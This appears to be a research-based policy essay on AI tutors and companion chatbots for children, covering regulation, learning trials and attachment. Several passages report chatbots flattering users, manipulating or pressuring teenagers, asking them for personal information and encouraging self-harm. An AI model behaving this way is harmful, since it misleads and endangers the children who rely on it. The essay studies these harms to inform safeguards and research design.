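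Her case against rules on sycophancy is weaker. She relies on a study in *Science* that found users prefer flattering models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that people want affirming language from safe systems. But a preference for bad advice is a reason to worry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that what appears to be the same study also found that one conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to repair a quarrel. Nora's parents would be unlikely to choose that setting if they understood it. Similarly, the opt-in flag does nothing for a child whose parents never set it.

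*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for a heavier obligation, a federal duty of care. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors when they design, build and run chatbots. They would also have to test for those harms and publish the results, and a court could hold them responsible if they failed. ARI argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises, and that teenagers may move to apps with weaker safeguards without their parents' knowledge. MacKenzie's *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST* reports the group's finding that American safeguards rely on age limits and parental controls, with few rules on how the models are designed.

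A general duty of care would cover harms that no legislator thought to list. Suppose Wren's operator notices that lonely children have begun opening the app before breakfast every day. Wren has said nothing forbidden, and nobody has exceeded two hours. Adam's Law would require a new risk assessment only when the operator substantially changed the product. A duty of care would require the operator to act on what it had seen. Nonnecke's *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* lists continuous monitoring for new harms among the benefits of such a duty.

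Ambrose answers that such a duty is too vague to follow. Companies afraid of lawsuits might block useful conversations about mental health or sexuality, and a judge would not decide what had been reasonable until years later. Lawsuits also help less when the company has run out of money, and ARI itself reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Specific defaults are easier to check, since an outsider can open a child's account and see whether memory is off. A duty of care would work best in addition to these defaults, to cover harms that settings do not address.

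The two approaches can attract the same supporters. Both ARI and the America First Policy Institute back the CHATBOT Act, the family-accounts bill that Senator Cruz introduced in April 2026, according to *Curtis, Colleagues Introduce Bill Giving Parents Control Over Kids’ AI Chatbot Use*, from Senator Curtis's office. The bill would require a family account for any child under 13 who uses a chatbot. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) explains that the safeguards would start at their most protective setting, with limits on time and memory. Ambrose likes the bill's parental controls but opposes its time limits and its ban on targeted advertising.

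### Who carries the burden

Critics of parental choice usually object that it makes parents responsible for products they did not design and cannot easily inspect. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* argues that technology is "more powerful and persuasive than the notion of personal responsibility". A parent with three children and a dozen apps cannot study every app's memory settings, and the children whose parents have the least time may use the apps most.

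Strict defaults answer part of this objection well. If Nora's parents do nothing, Wren forgets Jess, sends no notifications and stops after an hour. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported the bill, made the same point when it said that parents "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control". Only parents who want to loosen a protection have to act, so the child of a busy parent keeps all of them.

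The reply is less convincing if the operator keeps asking parents to loosen the settings. Adam's Law requires operators to promote parental controls through reminders and tutorials, and parents can use those controls to loosen settings as well as tighten them. Wren's operator could email Nora's parents every month to say that Wren would teach her better if it could remember her. The law bans manipulative design in these controls and requires operators to make them understandable to parents. But it doesn't require a warning about the risks of memory before a parent switches it on, and the operator may not know those risks.

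A parent could also agree to more than she wanted. The June version would have let parents control "whether and to what extent" the chatbot used memory, but the final law requires only that they can adjust the default, so an operator might offer a single switch. Nora's mother, who wants Wren to know about the bottom numbers, would then have to accept it remembering Pickle, Jess and everything else her daughter had typed. Separate switches for schoolwork, interests and personal matters would let her turn on the first and leave the others off.

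## Whether a character that remembers the child improves learning

Nora's mother might accept that single switch if Wren taught her daughter noticeably better with its memory on. Supporters of characters expect some such improvement. Researchers can test for it by giving similar children different versions of a tutor and comparing what they learn, but most experiments change several features at once, so it is hard to tell which helped.

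Wren might teach Nora well because it asks her to draw a bar before explaining anything, which is good tutoring. Its social manner, including its feathers, cheerful voice and use of her name, might also hold her attention. It also remembers both her habit of adding the bottom numbers and personal details, such as her dog. A plain program can ask for the same drawing and keep the same record of mistakes. The case for a persistent character therefore needs evidence that its manner, or its memory of Nora as a person, helps her learn more than good tutoring alone.

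Researchers usually express the difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a pupil from the middle of her year group to ahead of about 54% of it.

### Characters on a screen

Herman the Bug was a talkative, slightly churlish cartoon insect that helped pupils design plants for different environments. For *The Persona Effect* (1997), Lester, Converse and colleagues had 100 pupils, with an average age of 12, each spend about an hour with one of five versions of Herman. The versions looked and sounded alike but differed in the kinds of advice they gave, and one gave no advice on the problems. The pupils rated every version highly. The researchers concluded that a lifelike character, even an inexpressive one, can greatly improve how pupils see a lesson, which they called the persona effect.

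However, every pupil had a Herman, so the experiment could not show what the character added to the software. Scores on a 13-question test rose after the session, and they rose most with three versions that explained principles, such as why a plant in dim light needs large leaves. Pupils whose Herman gave no advice improved less than these groups, yet they rated the usefulness of his advice at 4.5 out of 5. Pupils whose Herman told them exactly which part to choose rated it at 4.1. Children's opinions of a character are evidently a poor measure of how much it has taught them.

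Later experiments did compare lessons with and without a character. Schroeder, Adesope and Gilbert (2013), in *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?*, pooled 43 studies with about 3,000 learners and found an average advantage of 0.19 SD for lessons with a character. The advantage was larger for school pupils than for older students. Castro-Alonso, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Multimedia Pedagogical Agents Predicted by Diverse Theories*, found an advantage of 0.20 SD. An advantage of that size is worth having if it lasts, since it would put the middle pupil taught with a character ahead of 58 in 100 pupils taught without one. But most of these characters presented a short, fixed lesson and kept no memory of the learner from earlier lessons. The results therefore support giving a tutor a face and a voice, but they don't show whether it should remember the child.

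### Sociable robots

Robots let researchers vary social behaviour more precisely, because they can program where the robot looks and when it waves. *The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme, 2015) describes an experiment on teaching prime numbers to children aged seven and eight at a British primary school. Of the 45 children in the analysis, 11 only practised division. The other 34 had a lesson of about 15 minutes from a talking screen, a friendly robot that copied a human tutor's manner, or an unfriendly robot that avoided eye contact and waved its greeting halfway through a sentence.

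| Who gave the lesson | Children | Average score before, out of 12 | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking screen | 11 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Friendly robot | 12 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Unfriendly robot | 11 | 6.3 | 8.5 |

Only the children with the unfriendly robot improved by a statistically significant amount, meaning more than chance would easily explain. The paper does not directly test one robot's gains against the other's, so this result does not show that friendliness did harm. Its figures imply a difference of less than one mark, with a margin of error of more than two marks either way. Kennedy and his co-authors acknowledge that two or three unusual children could have changed which results were significant. The friendly robot also taught differently, giving each child extra practice on the divisions she had got wrong and repeating a lesson only after a mistake.

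The experiment provides better evidence that a friendly robot distracts children. While the robot worked through examples on the screen, children looked at the friendly robot for 27 seconds in every minute and at the unfriendly robot for 17. Only 17% of children with the friendly robot said afterwards that it was like a teacher, compared with 64% of those with the unfriendly one, although the experimenters had told all of them that it was a teacher. Wren could distract Nora in the same way by hopping about while she reads an example.

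Kennedy's later work is more favourable to sociable robots. Kennedy (2017) found in *The Impact of Robot Tutor Social Behaviour on Children* that children generally learned more when a robot made greater use of behaviours that signal closeness, though these signals also had to fit together. Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme (2017) add in *The Impact of Robot Tutor Nonverbal Social Behavior on Child Learning* that such behaviour does not account for all the differences in learning.

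*Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots* (Vogt and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger trial, which compared a robot with a tablet for teaching English words to Dutch children. The trial involved 194 children aged five and six, and the researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance. Three groups had seven lessons on 34 words, either from a robot that acted out the words with gestures, from a robot that did not, or from a tablet. A fourth group only danced with the robot. Two to five weeks after the last lesson, children in each of the taught groups could translate about 8 of the words into Dutch on average, compared with about 4 in the dancing group. The robots did no better than the tablet, and the gestures made no difference. The robot has done better in some smaller experiments.

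This trial is weaker evidence about character than it seems, because the tablet played the robot's voice. Vogt and colleagues report that every taught group heard the same script, including a personal greeting and a reminder of the previous meeting. Only the robot's body and gestures varied. If the result carries over to Wren, the bird would teach no better inside a soft toy than on the tablet. Children in all three groups also spent most of the lesson playing games on a tablet, which gave the robot less chance to help.

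In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019), 17 children aged four to six swapped stories with a robot in eight sessions over two months. For some children, the robot matched its stories to the child's language level. Those children came to copy the robot's language more, and the children who used more of its phrases scored higher on a vocabulary test. Rapport may have helped them learn, but children who pick up words easily would also copy more phrases. A program without a personality can also choose stories of the right difficulty.

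Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017) placed robots in two matched primary-school classrooms for two weeks. Children learned more of an unfamiliar subject with a robot that personalised its behaviour than with one that did not, and accepted it more readily. This is some of the most favourable evidence for a tutor that adapts to the child as a companion might. But only one class used each version, so a difference between the classes or their teachers could have produced the result.

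### Conversation without a relationship

Ying Xu's experiments test what happens when a program asks a child questions and responds to the answers. In *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement* (2022), Xu, Aubele and colleagues assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either an adult or a program. In each group, half the children also had a conversation about the story as they listened. The conversation improved their understanding about as much with the program as with the adult. Children who had the conversation also made more remarks about the story and fewer irrelevant ones.

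In this experiment, having a conversation mattered more than who the child had it with, at least for understanding one story. The result is encouraging for AI tutors in general, including those without a personality. It also suggests that any benefit from Elinor, the cartoon bunny that listens to children's answers, may come from asking a well-timed question and reacting to what the child says. Neither Elinor nor the program in the experiment needed a shared history with the child to do that.

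In Mackie's report on chatbot legislation, Xu claims this benefit only for AI built around principles of learning.

### Tutors that run on language models

Mackie also cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies that found large improvements in learning from AI in structured educational settings. That average deserves caution. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in what appears to be the same collection, about 70% of the studies measuring learning performance lasted eight weeks or less, and a typical group had around 36 students. Short trials tend to overstate the benefits of a new product, because students pay more attention to anything new.

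Evidence from longer use is scarce. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutors for learners of all ages. Most assessed whether the tutor's replies looked like good teaching. Only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. The reviewers conclude that these tutors can teach, depending on how they are designed and whether students engage with them. They also describe a tutor in which two programs acted out a script. Learners were more engaged than when they read the material, but did not learn significantly more in the short term.

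*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that in the British trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, pupils whose tutor used the model's drafts did at least as well on every measure of learning as those who chatted with a human tutor. They solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for the human tutors' pupils. But a teacher checked every draft, and both organisations that ran the trial had an interest in the result. They also did not compare the named tutor with a nameless one.

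The trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, is much larger and independent of the operator. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Some used Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which was set to coach them rather than give answers, during their daily remedial maths sessions. The paper reports a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, enough to move the middle pupil ahead of about 53 in 100 pupils. Khan Academy's exercises produce similar gains without AI, so the tutor may have added very little.

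One likely reason is that pupils hardly talked to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low found that 96% tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. According to the education news site Chalkbeat, many pupils went off topic or tried to get the tutor to give them the answer. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers a figure of 0.14 SD for pupils below their grade level, adjusted for the effect of a full year of active participation (*What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). This may be a fair estimate of what regular practice could achieve, but most pupils did not practise that way, and it doesn't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises.

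This result is the best argument for characters. If pupils ignore a competent tutor, a character they like might get them to use it, and even a small increase in use could matter more than better hints. This is a guess, because the trial did not vary Khanmigo's personality. Pupils might chat with Wren about Pickle and still type only bare answers to the fractions questions. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that "human attention" may be the key ingredient, in which case a teacher who asks how the practice went could do more than any character.

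### What a record of schoolwork adds

Chung and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a tutor should remember something. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, where every student had the same lectures and the same chatbot. For a random half of the students, an algorithm picked practice problems to suit each individual. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The students with individually chosen problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a supervised written exam without AI.

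The algorithm estimates each student's starting level, the highest level she could reach with practice, and how fast she learns. After each problem, a language model uses the student's attempts and her chat with the tutor to assess how many serious attempts she needed and whether she was trying to understand or just wanted the answer. The algorithm then updates its estimates, simulates many possible sequences of upcoming problems at four levels of difficulty, and gives her the first problem from the best sequence.

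The researchers compare the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling "according to some estimates", though such conversions are very rough. A gain of this size would put the middle student ahead of about 56 in 100 students. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. Most of the others were excluded because they dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a version of the course that was not comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the two groups. The participants were teenagers working towards a certificate they could use in university applications, so younger children doing ordinary schoolwork might respond differently.

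Still, the trial shows that a record of a student's work can improve learning without any mention of a shared past. The algorithm used the record to change the student's next problem.

In the cautious way around California's memory rule, the operator keeps Nora's marks but not what she said in the chat. Chung and colleagues found that chats and edits in the Taipei system tracked a student's progress more precisely than conventional measures did, so an operator that kept only marks might choose worse problems. The trial did not test this directly, because the comparison group had no adaptive sequence at all.

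A tutor that stores a record of a child may not use it well. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 20 explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to decide what the tutor did next. They also cite a benchmark in which language models changed their teaching only slightly when given information about a student's errors. Wren could mention Tuesday's mistake to Nora in a friendly voice and then give her the same hint it would have given anyone.

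### When the program does the thinking

A tutor that children enjoy using can leave them knowing less through cognitive offloading, which means letting the program do the thinking that the learner was meant to do. If Nora copies 5/8 from a chatbot, her worksheet is correct, but she has had no practice working out why the bottom number stays the same.

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025), measured the harm AI tutors can do to learning among nearly a thousand pupils in grades nine to eleven at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher first reviewed the topic. The pupils then practised with either their books and notes alone or one of two tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and finally they all took a test without help.

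One tutor worked like an ordinary chatbot and would give the answer to anyone who asked. The other had instructions that included the correct solution, common mistakes and teachers' advice on hints, and it was not supposed to give the answer away.

| Pupils' resources during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
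| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer. They did not realise that they had learned less, just as Herman's pupils praised advice they had not received. Judged by practice scores alone, either tutor would have looked like a great success to its operator. The tutor that gave hints avoided most of the harm but did not raise test scores.

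England's Department for Education builds the same remedy into its standards. In *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, the minister said the update to the standards would prevent AI "acting as a substitute for cognitive development". *Generative AI* says products should withhold final answers and full worked examples by default. A product should ask the learner to try a first step or explain what she understands, start with a hint, and add detail gradually. It should show a full solution only after she has made a genuine attempt, except in specific cases such as reviewing earlier knowledge.

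If Nora asks Wren for the answer to 3/8 + 2/8, Wren might first ask what the 8 means. If that doesn't help, it could ask her to draw a bar with eight parts. It could then shade the first three for her. It would show the solution only after she had tried to finish the sum herself.

The Department also wants products to make it harder to switch between modes. A product may have a coaching mode that holds answers back and a writing or research mode that gives them more freely. If pupils could switch with one click, they could avoid every rule about hints, so the product should slow the switch down or require a teacher's approval.

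Products should detect offloading and report it to teachers, including how often pupils ask for it and how much of it the product delivers. Examples in *Generative AI* include pasting text into an answer box, clicking to reveal a solution, and accepting a suggestion that fills in most of the answer. These actions suggest offloading but don't prove it, since a child may paste her own work from another document.

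"Genuine attempt" is the hardest term to apply, because Nora could type 1/1 and wait. The Taipei platform already tries to address this by using a language model to distinguish serious attempts from trivial ones and by disabling copying and pasting. But the rules cannot make children think, and when Khanmigo was set to coach pupils in Tennessee, they typed bare answers or pleaded for the solution. The evidence that the Department's remedy protects against the harm in the Turkish trial is strong, but the evidence that it increases learning is much weaker.

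The remedy is the same whether or not the tutor has a character. A friendly persona could make a child more willing to accept a hint, or it could lead the model to act so eager to please that it gives the answer to a child who begs. An operator can test for this before release by having adults repeatedly ask for the same answers from a plain version of the tutor and from the version with the Wren persona, then counting how often each one provides them.

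### A trial that would isolate persistent identity

None of the experiments described here tests the effect of persistent identity alone. Vogt and colleagues gave every taught group the same reminders of earlier meetings. The Taipei trial changed how the platform used its records but did not change the character. Baxter and colleagues came closer by comparing a robot that personalised its behaviour with a standard one, but the two differed in more than whether the child recognised the robot as the same individual.

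An operator can switch each part of Wren on or off separately, so it could run the missing trial. Every child would get the same lessons, the same hint rules, and problems chosen based on the same kind of schoolwork record. The versions of Wren would differ only in how the tutor presents itself and what it mentions aloud.

| Character | What it mentions from earlier sessions | What a comparison with the row above would test |
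|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | |
| Wren | Nothing | The social manner |
| Wren | Schoolwork | Talking about past lessons |
| Wren | Schoolwork and Pickle | Personal memory |
| A different character each week | Schoolwork and Pickle | Whether the character has to stay the same |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the character's persistence, because both versions know the same things about the child. LearnerX's switchable personas work much like the version in the last row. The trial leaves out Jess because asking about a quarrel would expose children to an extra risk and would have nothing to do with fractions.

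The trial should last at least a school term, so that the novelty wears off, and end with a test that children take without the tutor. A second test a month later, with some unfamiliar kinds of problem, would show whether the learning lasted. The researchers would also have to read samples of the conversations, because a language model playing a bird may give different hints from one writing plainly, even when both follow the same teaching rules.

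Such a trial would need roughly 1,600 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two versions. It would need about half as many if an earlier test explained half the variation in scores. With 11 or 12 children in a group, as in the prime-number experiment, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.2 SD, far bigger than a change of manner is likely to produce.

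Classmates would also compare their tutors. Some of the Dutch children given the tablet were disappointed that their friends got the robot. A child who wants the bird may try less hard with the plain version. Giving a whole class the same version would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need still more children, because pupils in one class share a teacher and tend to have similar results.

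England's standards give an operator some reason to pay for all this. *Generative AI* says suppliers should support their claims with robust and transparent evidence, and publish a child-development impact plan with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates. An operator would need a result like this to back up a claim to schools that Wren teaches better because it knows the child.

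## What attachment to the program does to children

A trial of that size would end by taking Wren away from thousands of children, so the researchers would need some idea beforehand of how fond of the bird the children were likely to become. Most experiments with children test only whether a child treats a program as something to be fond of, which researchers can observe in one afternoon in a laboratory. They can learn little in that time about whether the child will keep coming back to the program or mind losing it.

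### Whether bonds form, and at what ages

*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviews 35 studies of under-18s using chatbots built on language models. Jayathilake and Ma searched three databases for work published between 2022 and August 2025, read 178 papers in full, and kept those that reported original data on children using an identified model. They included studies regardless of how strong their methods were, because they wanted to describe a new field rather than calculate an average effect.

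The review identifies four features that lead children to treat a chatbot as a person. In 19 studies the program had a human-like persona, with a backstory, a voice or the word "I". In 16 it behaved like a supportive friend, in 14 it adapted its help to the child as a teacher would, and in ten it was a non-human character, such as an emu, a penguin or a tree. That last feature counts against Adams's hope that a blue monster would help children remember that the program is pretend. Jayathilake and Ma conclude that coherent conversation may be enough to make a child personify a program, whatever it looks like. If so, removing Wren's feathers would change little if it still talked the same way. The review cannot rank the four features, though, because it collects what researchers noticed in very different programs.

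Children's responses fall into five groups. In the largest, with 20 studies, children regarded the chatbot as a friend, a teacher or occasionally a parent. In 12 studies they explained breakdowns in human terms, saying that a silent program was tired, hungry or dead. In another 12, children said please and thank you to the chatbot but sometimes felt stupid beside it, and some teenagers abused it on purpose. Children in ten studies tested how close they could get to it by telling it secrets or checking whether it remembered what they had said. The last eight studies describe children who held two views at once. A child might correctly explain that people had programmed the chatbot, then ask it for its favourite colour.

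Some children became frustrated when a chatbot they considered a friend forgot their shared history. If Wren kept its name and feathers but had its memory switched off by default, as California will require, it could disappoint Nora in the same way every afternoon. The operator could prevent some of this disappointment by telling her at the start that the program does not remember chats.

The review is less reliable on age. It sorts children into Piaget's stages of development, but counts a study that covered several stages towards all of them. Its discussion warns of "emotional dependency" from about age seven, but the three studies it cites are listed in its results under intimate disclosure, and a child can tell a program secrets without depending on it. The finding that teenagers form romantic attachments comes from a single study. Few studies included children under six, and most lasted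 only one or a few sessions, so Jayathilake and Ma say little can be concluded about long-term effects.

An older experiment, *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), compared ages more directly. It introduced 90 children to Robovie, a humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled from another room. Robovie showed each child an aquarium, chatted, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. After about 15 minutes, an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn in the game and sent the robot to a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it was scared of the dark. The researchers then interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

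| Child's answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I might go to Robovie for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to stop Robovie's turn | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

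There were only 30 children at each age, so small differences in the table mean little. The 15-year-olds did see Robovie as less of a social and moral being than the younger children. Fewer 15-year-olds than nine-year-olds believed that it had feelings, but the two groups were about equally willing to go to it for comfort. Reminding a teenager that Wren is a program may therefore correct what she believes without reducing how much she wants to talk to it.

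These figures are hard to apply to a tutor. Robovie's script had it tell the children that it had feelings and then act out distress, which an honest Wren would never do. A person was also deciding how the robot responded, and the children met it only once. Kahn and colleagues show how readily a child will consider a machine a friend after fifteen minutes, but not whether she would think about it the next day.

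For children up to five, the evidence comes mainly from the University of Cambridge project on talking toys. Its researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres with Gabbo, a soft toy that runs on generative AI, and interviewed each child and a parent. They also held focus groups and workshops with early-years staff and 19 leaders of children's charities. Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautions that this may have been ordinary imagination, since small children also kiss toys that cannot talk. Unlike those toys, however, Gabbo answers the children. According to The Childhood Trust, which supported the research, the project recommends that regulators limit toys' ability to affirm friendship with young children.

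### What teenagers report

Surveys reach far more people than these experiments, but mostly teenagers. In Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The survey classed 52% as regular users because they used one at least a few times a month, which is a low bar for attachment. It counted apps such as Replika and general chatbots used as companions, but not homework helpers. Jacqueline Nesi, a researcher on teenagers and technology, thinks the figures may be slightly inflated if some respondents counted any chatbot as a companion, according to Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*.

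Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* summarises a larger national survey, in which Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin questioned 3,466 teenagers in the same age range. Among those who had used a chatbot, 85% had used one for entertainment, 60.1% for friendship, 49.2% for emotional or mental-health support, and more than a third for romantic companionship.

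Hinduja and Patchin also asked about 13 kinds of harm, and 47.1% of users reported at least one. The university's release at one point gives this as a share of all the teenagers surveyed, but *Conversational AI Chatbots and US Teens* (2026), from the researchers' own Cyberbullying Research Center, applies it to chatbot users, which makes it about 28% of all teenagers. The harms vary greatly in seriousness. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a chatbot had asked 32.3% of users for personal information in a way that made them uncomfortable, and that 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured. Thirteen-year-olds reported several harms, including encouragement of self-harm, more often than older teenagers did.

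Estimates of how many teenagers turn to chatbots for comfort differ widely. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% had used them for emotional support or advice. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites another national survey in which 18% used AI for "personal and relational support". Hinduja and Patchin's figure works out to about 30% of all teenagers. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap, and none of these figures measures how many teenagers are emotionally attached to a machine.

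The messages children type are a useful check on their survey answers. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed messages that 3,363 American children typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The children's parents had installed a paid monitoring app with its own keyboard. The researchers grouped the messages by child, app and day. A language model then sorted each group into themes, and the researchers checked its results against human coding.

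About a quarter of the children talked to a chatbot as a friend on at least one day, but such talk appeared on only 6% of the days recorded. About 12% sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness at least once, and such requests appeared on 3% of days. Practical use was much more common, at 62% of days. Most of the children who try a chatbot as a confidant don't seem to do it often.

Practical tasks appeared in chatbot use on 80% of days at ages 16 and 17, but on only about half of days among children under 12. The younger children did more role-play, some of it violent or sexual. These figures are uncertain because the youngest groups were small, some parents may have entered the wrong birth date, and siblings may have borrowed the device. Families who pay for monitoring are also unusual. The pattern still suggests that a nine-year-old is more likely than a 17-year-old to approach a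 chatbot as a character to play with, which is how Wren presents itself.

Neither kind of data can show what the program did to the child. Hinduja and Patchin asked each teenager once, and Maheux and colleagues recorded messages over months but did not measure wellbeing or see the chatbot's replies. If lonely children use companions more, the program may have made them lonely, or they may have started using it because they were already lonely. Children who report on themselves may also misremember or be too embarrassed to answer accurately. To separate cause from effect, researchers would have to follow the same children over time, and preferably assign some of them at random to a version in which the character is less prominent.

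### How a bond could harm or help

The most common fear is that time with the program will replace time with people. Common Sense Media's survey is somewhat reassuring. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 80% of the companion users surveyed spend more time with real friends than with AI companions, and that 67% find talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people. But a child can keep her friends and still take important conversations to the program. In the same survey, a third of users had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

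Secrecy makes attachment harder to notice. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. According to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026), 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and nearly two-thirds of those had told nobody they had done so, though they may have talked to someone about the problem itself. In the worst cases, as the parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine describe them, the chatbot became the main confidant of a child in danger.

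A second worry is that children will lose the habit of dealing with friction. Jess sulks, interrupts and wants her turn, while Wren is always pleased to see Nora and never needs anything from her. A child who spends enough time with Wren might find her classmates tiresome or give up on a quarrel sooner. The evidence is indirect. The finding that a flattering AI makes people less willing to repair a quarrel, which *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* also cites, concerns flattery rather than a long relationship. Operators can also design a warm chatbot to encourage a child to go back to her friends.

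In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, to read two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke as a friend, said it cared and promised always to listen. In the other, it was kind but reminded the pupil that AI has no feelings. Both chatbots encouraged her to raise it with the group.

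The children more often preferred the friendly chatbot, while parents favoured the plain one more than their children did. On a five-point scale, the children's average rating for emotional closeness was 3.62 for the friendly version and 2.83 for the plain one. They also trusted the friendly version more, at 3.95 against 3.64. The abstract describes the two as similarly helpful, though the average ratings were 4.29 and 3.88. Both gave much the same advice, so most of the difference in closeness comes from their manner. However, the children only read the conversations and did not take part in them.

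Children who preferred the friendly version had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plain version or liked both. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that people look to technology for what they lack elsewhere. A character that mildly amuses most of a class could mean a great deal to a child who has nobody to sit with. The trial of Wren should therefore measure loneliness at the start and report the results for lonely children separately, because an average across all the children could hide serious harm to a few.

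The third mechanism is disclosure, which can help or harm a child. In a survey of over a thousand American children aged 9 to 17 by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, 29% had asked a chatbot for guidance on a sensitive or intimate topic (Education Week, 2026). Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm* (2026) adds that children who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as children who had been bullied online. They may have turned to a program because they were ashamed to tell an adult. Disclosure could protect a child if the program brings in a capable adult, but a child it misunderstands may not try again. When a three-year-old in the Cambridge study told the toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and suggested carrying on with the fun.

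Supporters of companions say a shy child can benefit from rehearsing an awkward conversation with a program before having it with a friend. Maheux and colleagues found that 15% of the children they observed had asked for this kind of help at least once, such as help telling a parent about a bad grade. Rehearsal has an end, and it is meant to prepare the child to talk to another person. Records of typing cannot show whether it makes the real conversation go better.

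Comfort is the other likely benefit, especially for a child who has no one else. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which adults said that talking to a companion made them less lonely because they felt heard. Without a chatbot, a child may not have a good listener to turn to. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* notes that four in ten American teenagers with a recent episode of major depression report receiving no mental-health services. But a child can feel better after talking to a chatbot and still grow dependent on it. Kim and colleagues also cite a study in which people felt a stronger bond after a week with a warm chatbot than after a week with a less personal one.

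Boys may be more drawn than girls to chatbots as friends. In the United States, 46% of teenage boys and 33% of teenage girls see a chatbot as a potential friend, according to Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026). Hinduja and Patchin also found that boys were more likely than girls to report using chatbots for friendship and emotional support. A school that watches only for withdrawn girls could miss many of the pupils who use chatbots this way.

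### When the program disappears

Product closures show how much children mind losing a program. Moxie was a talking robot that the American company Embodied sold for $799 to help children of about five to ten practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Moxie needed remote servers to hold a conversation, so it would stop talking when the company stopped paying for them. Embodied could not give families a firm date or promise refunds.

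Parents had to explain this to their children, and the company supplied a letter to help them do so. Some parents posted videos of their children crying. Within weeks the company also announced OpenMoxie, software that would let owners with technical skills keep the robot running from a home computer. The videos are good evidence that some children were very upset, but they don't show how many, since parents whose children weren't upset had little reason to post a video. Nobody followed the children afterwards to see how long the sadness lasted.

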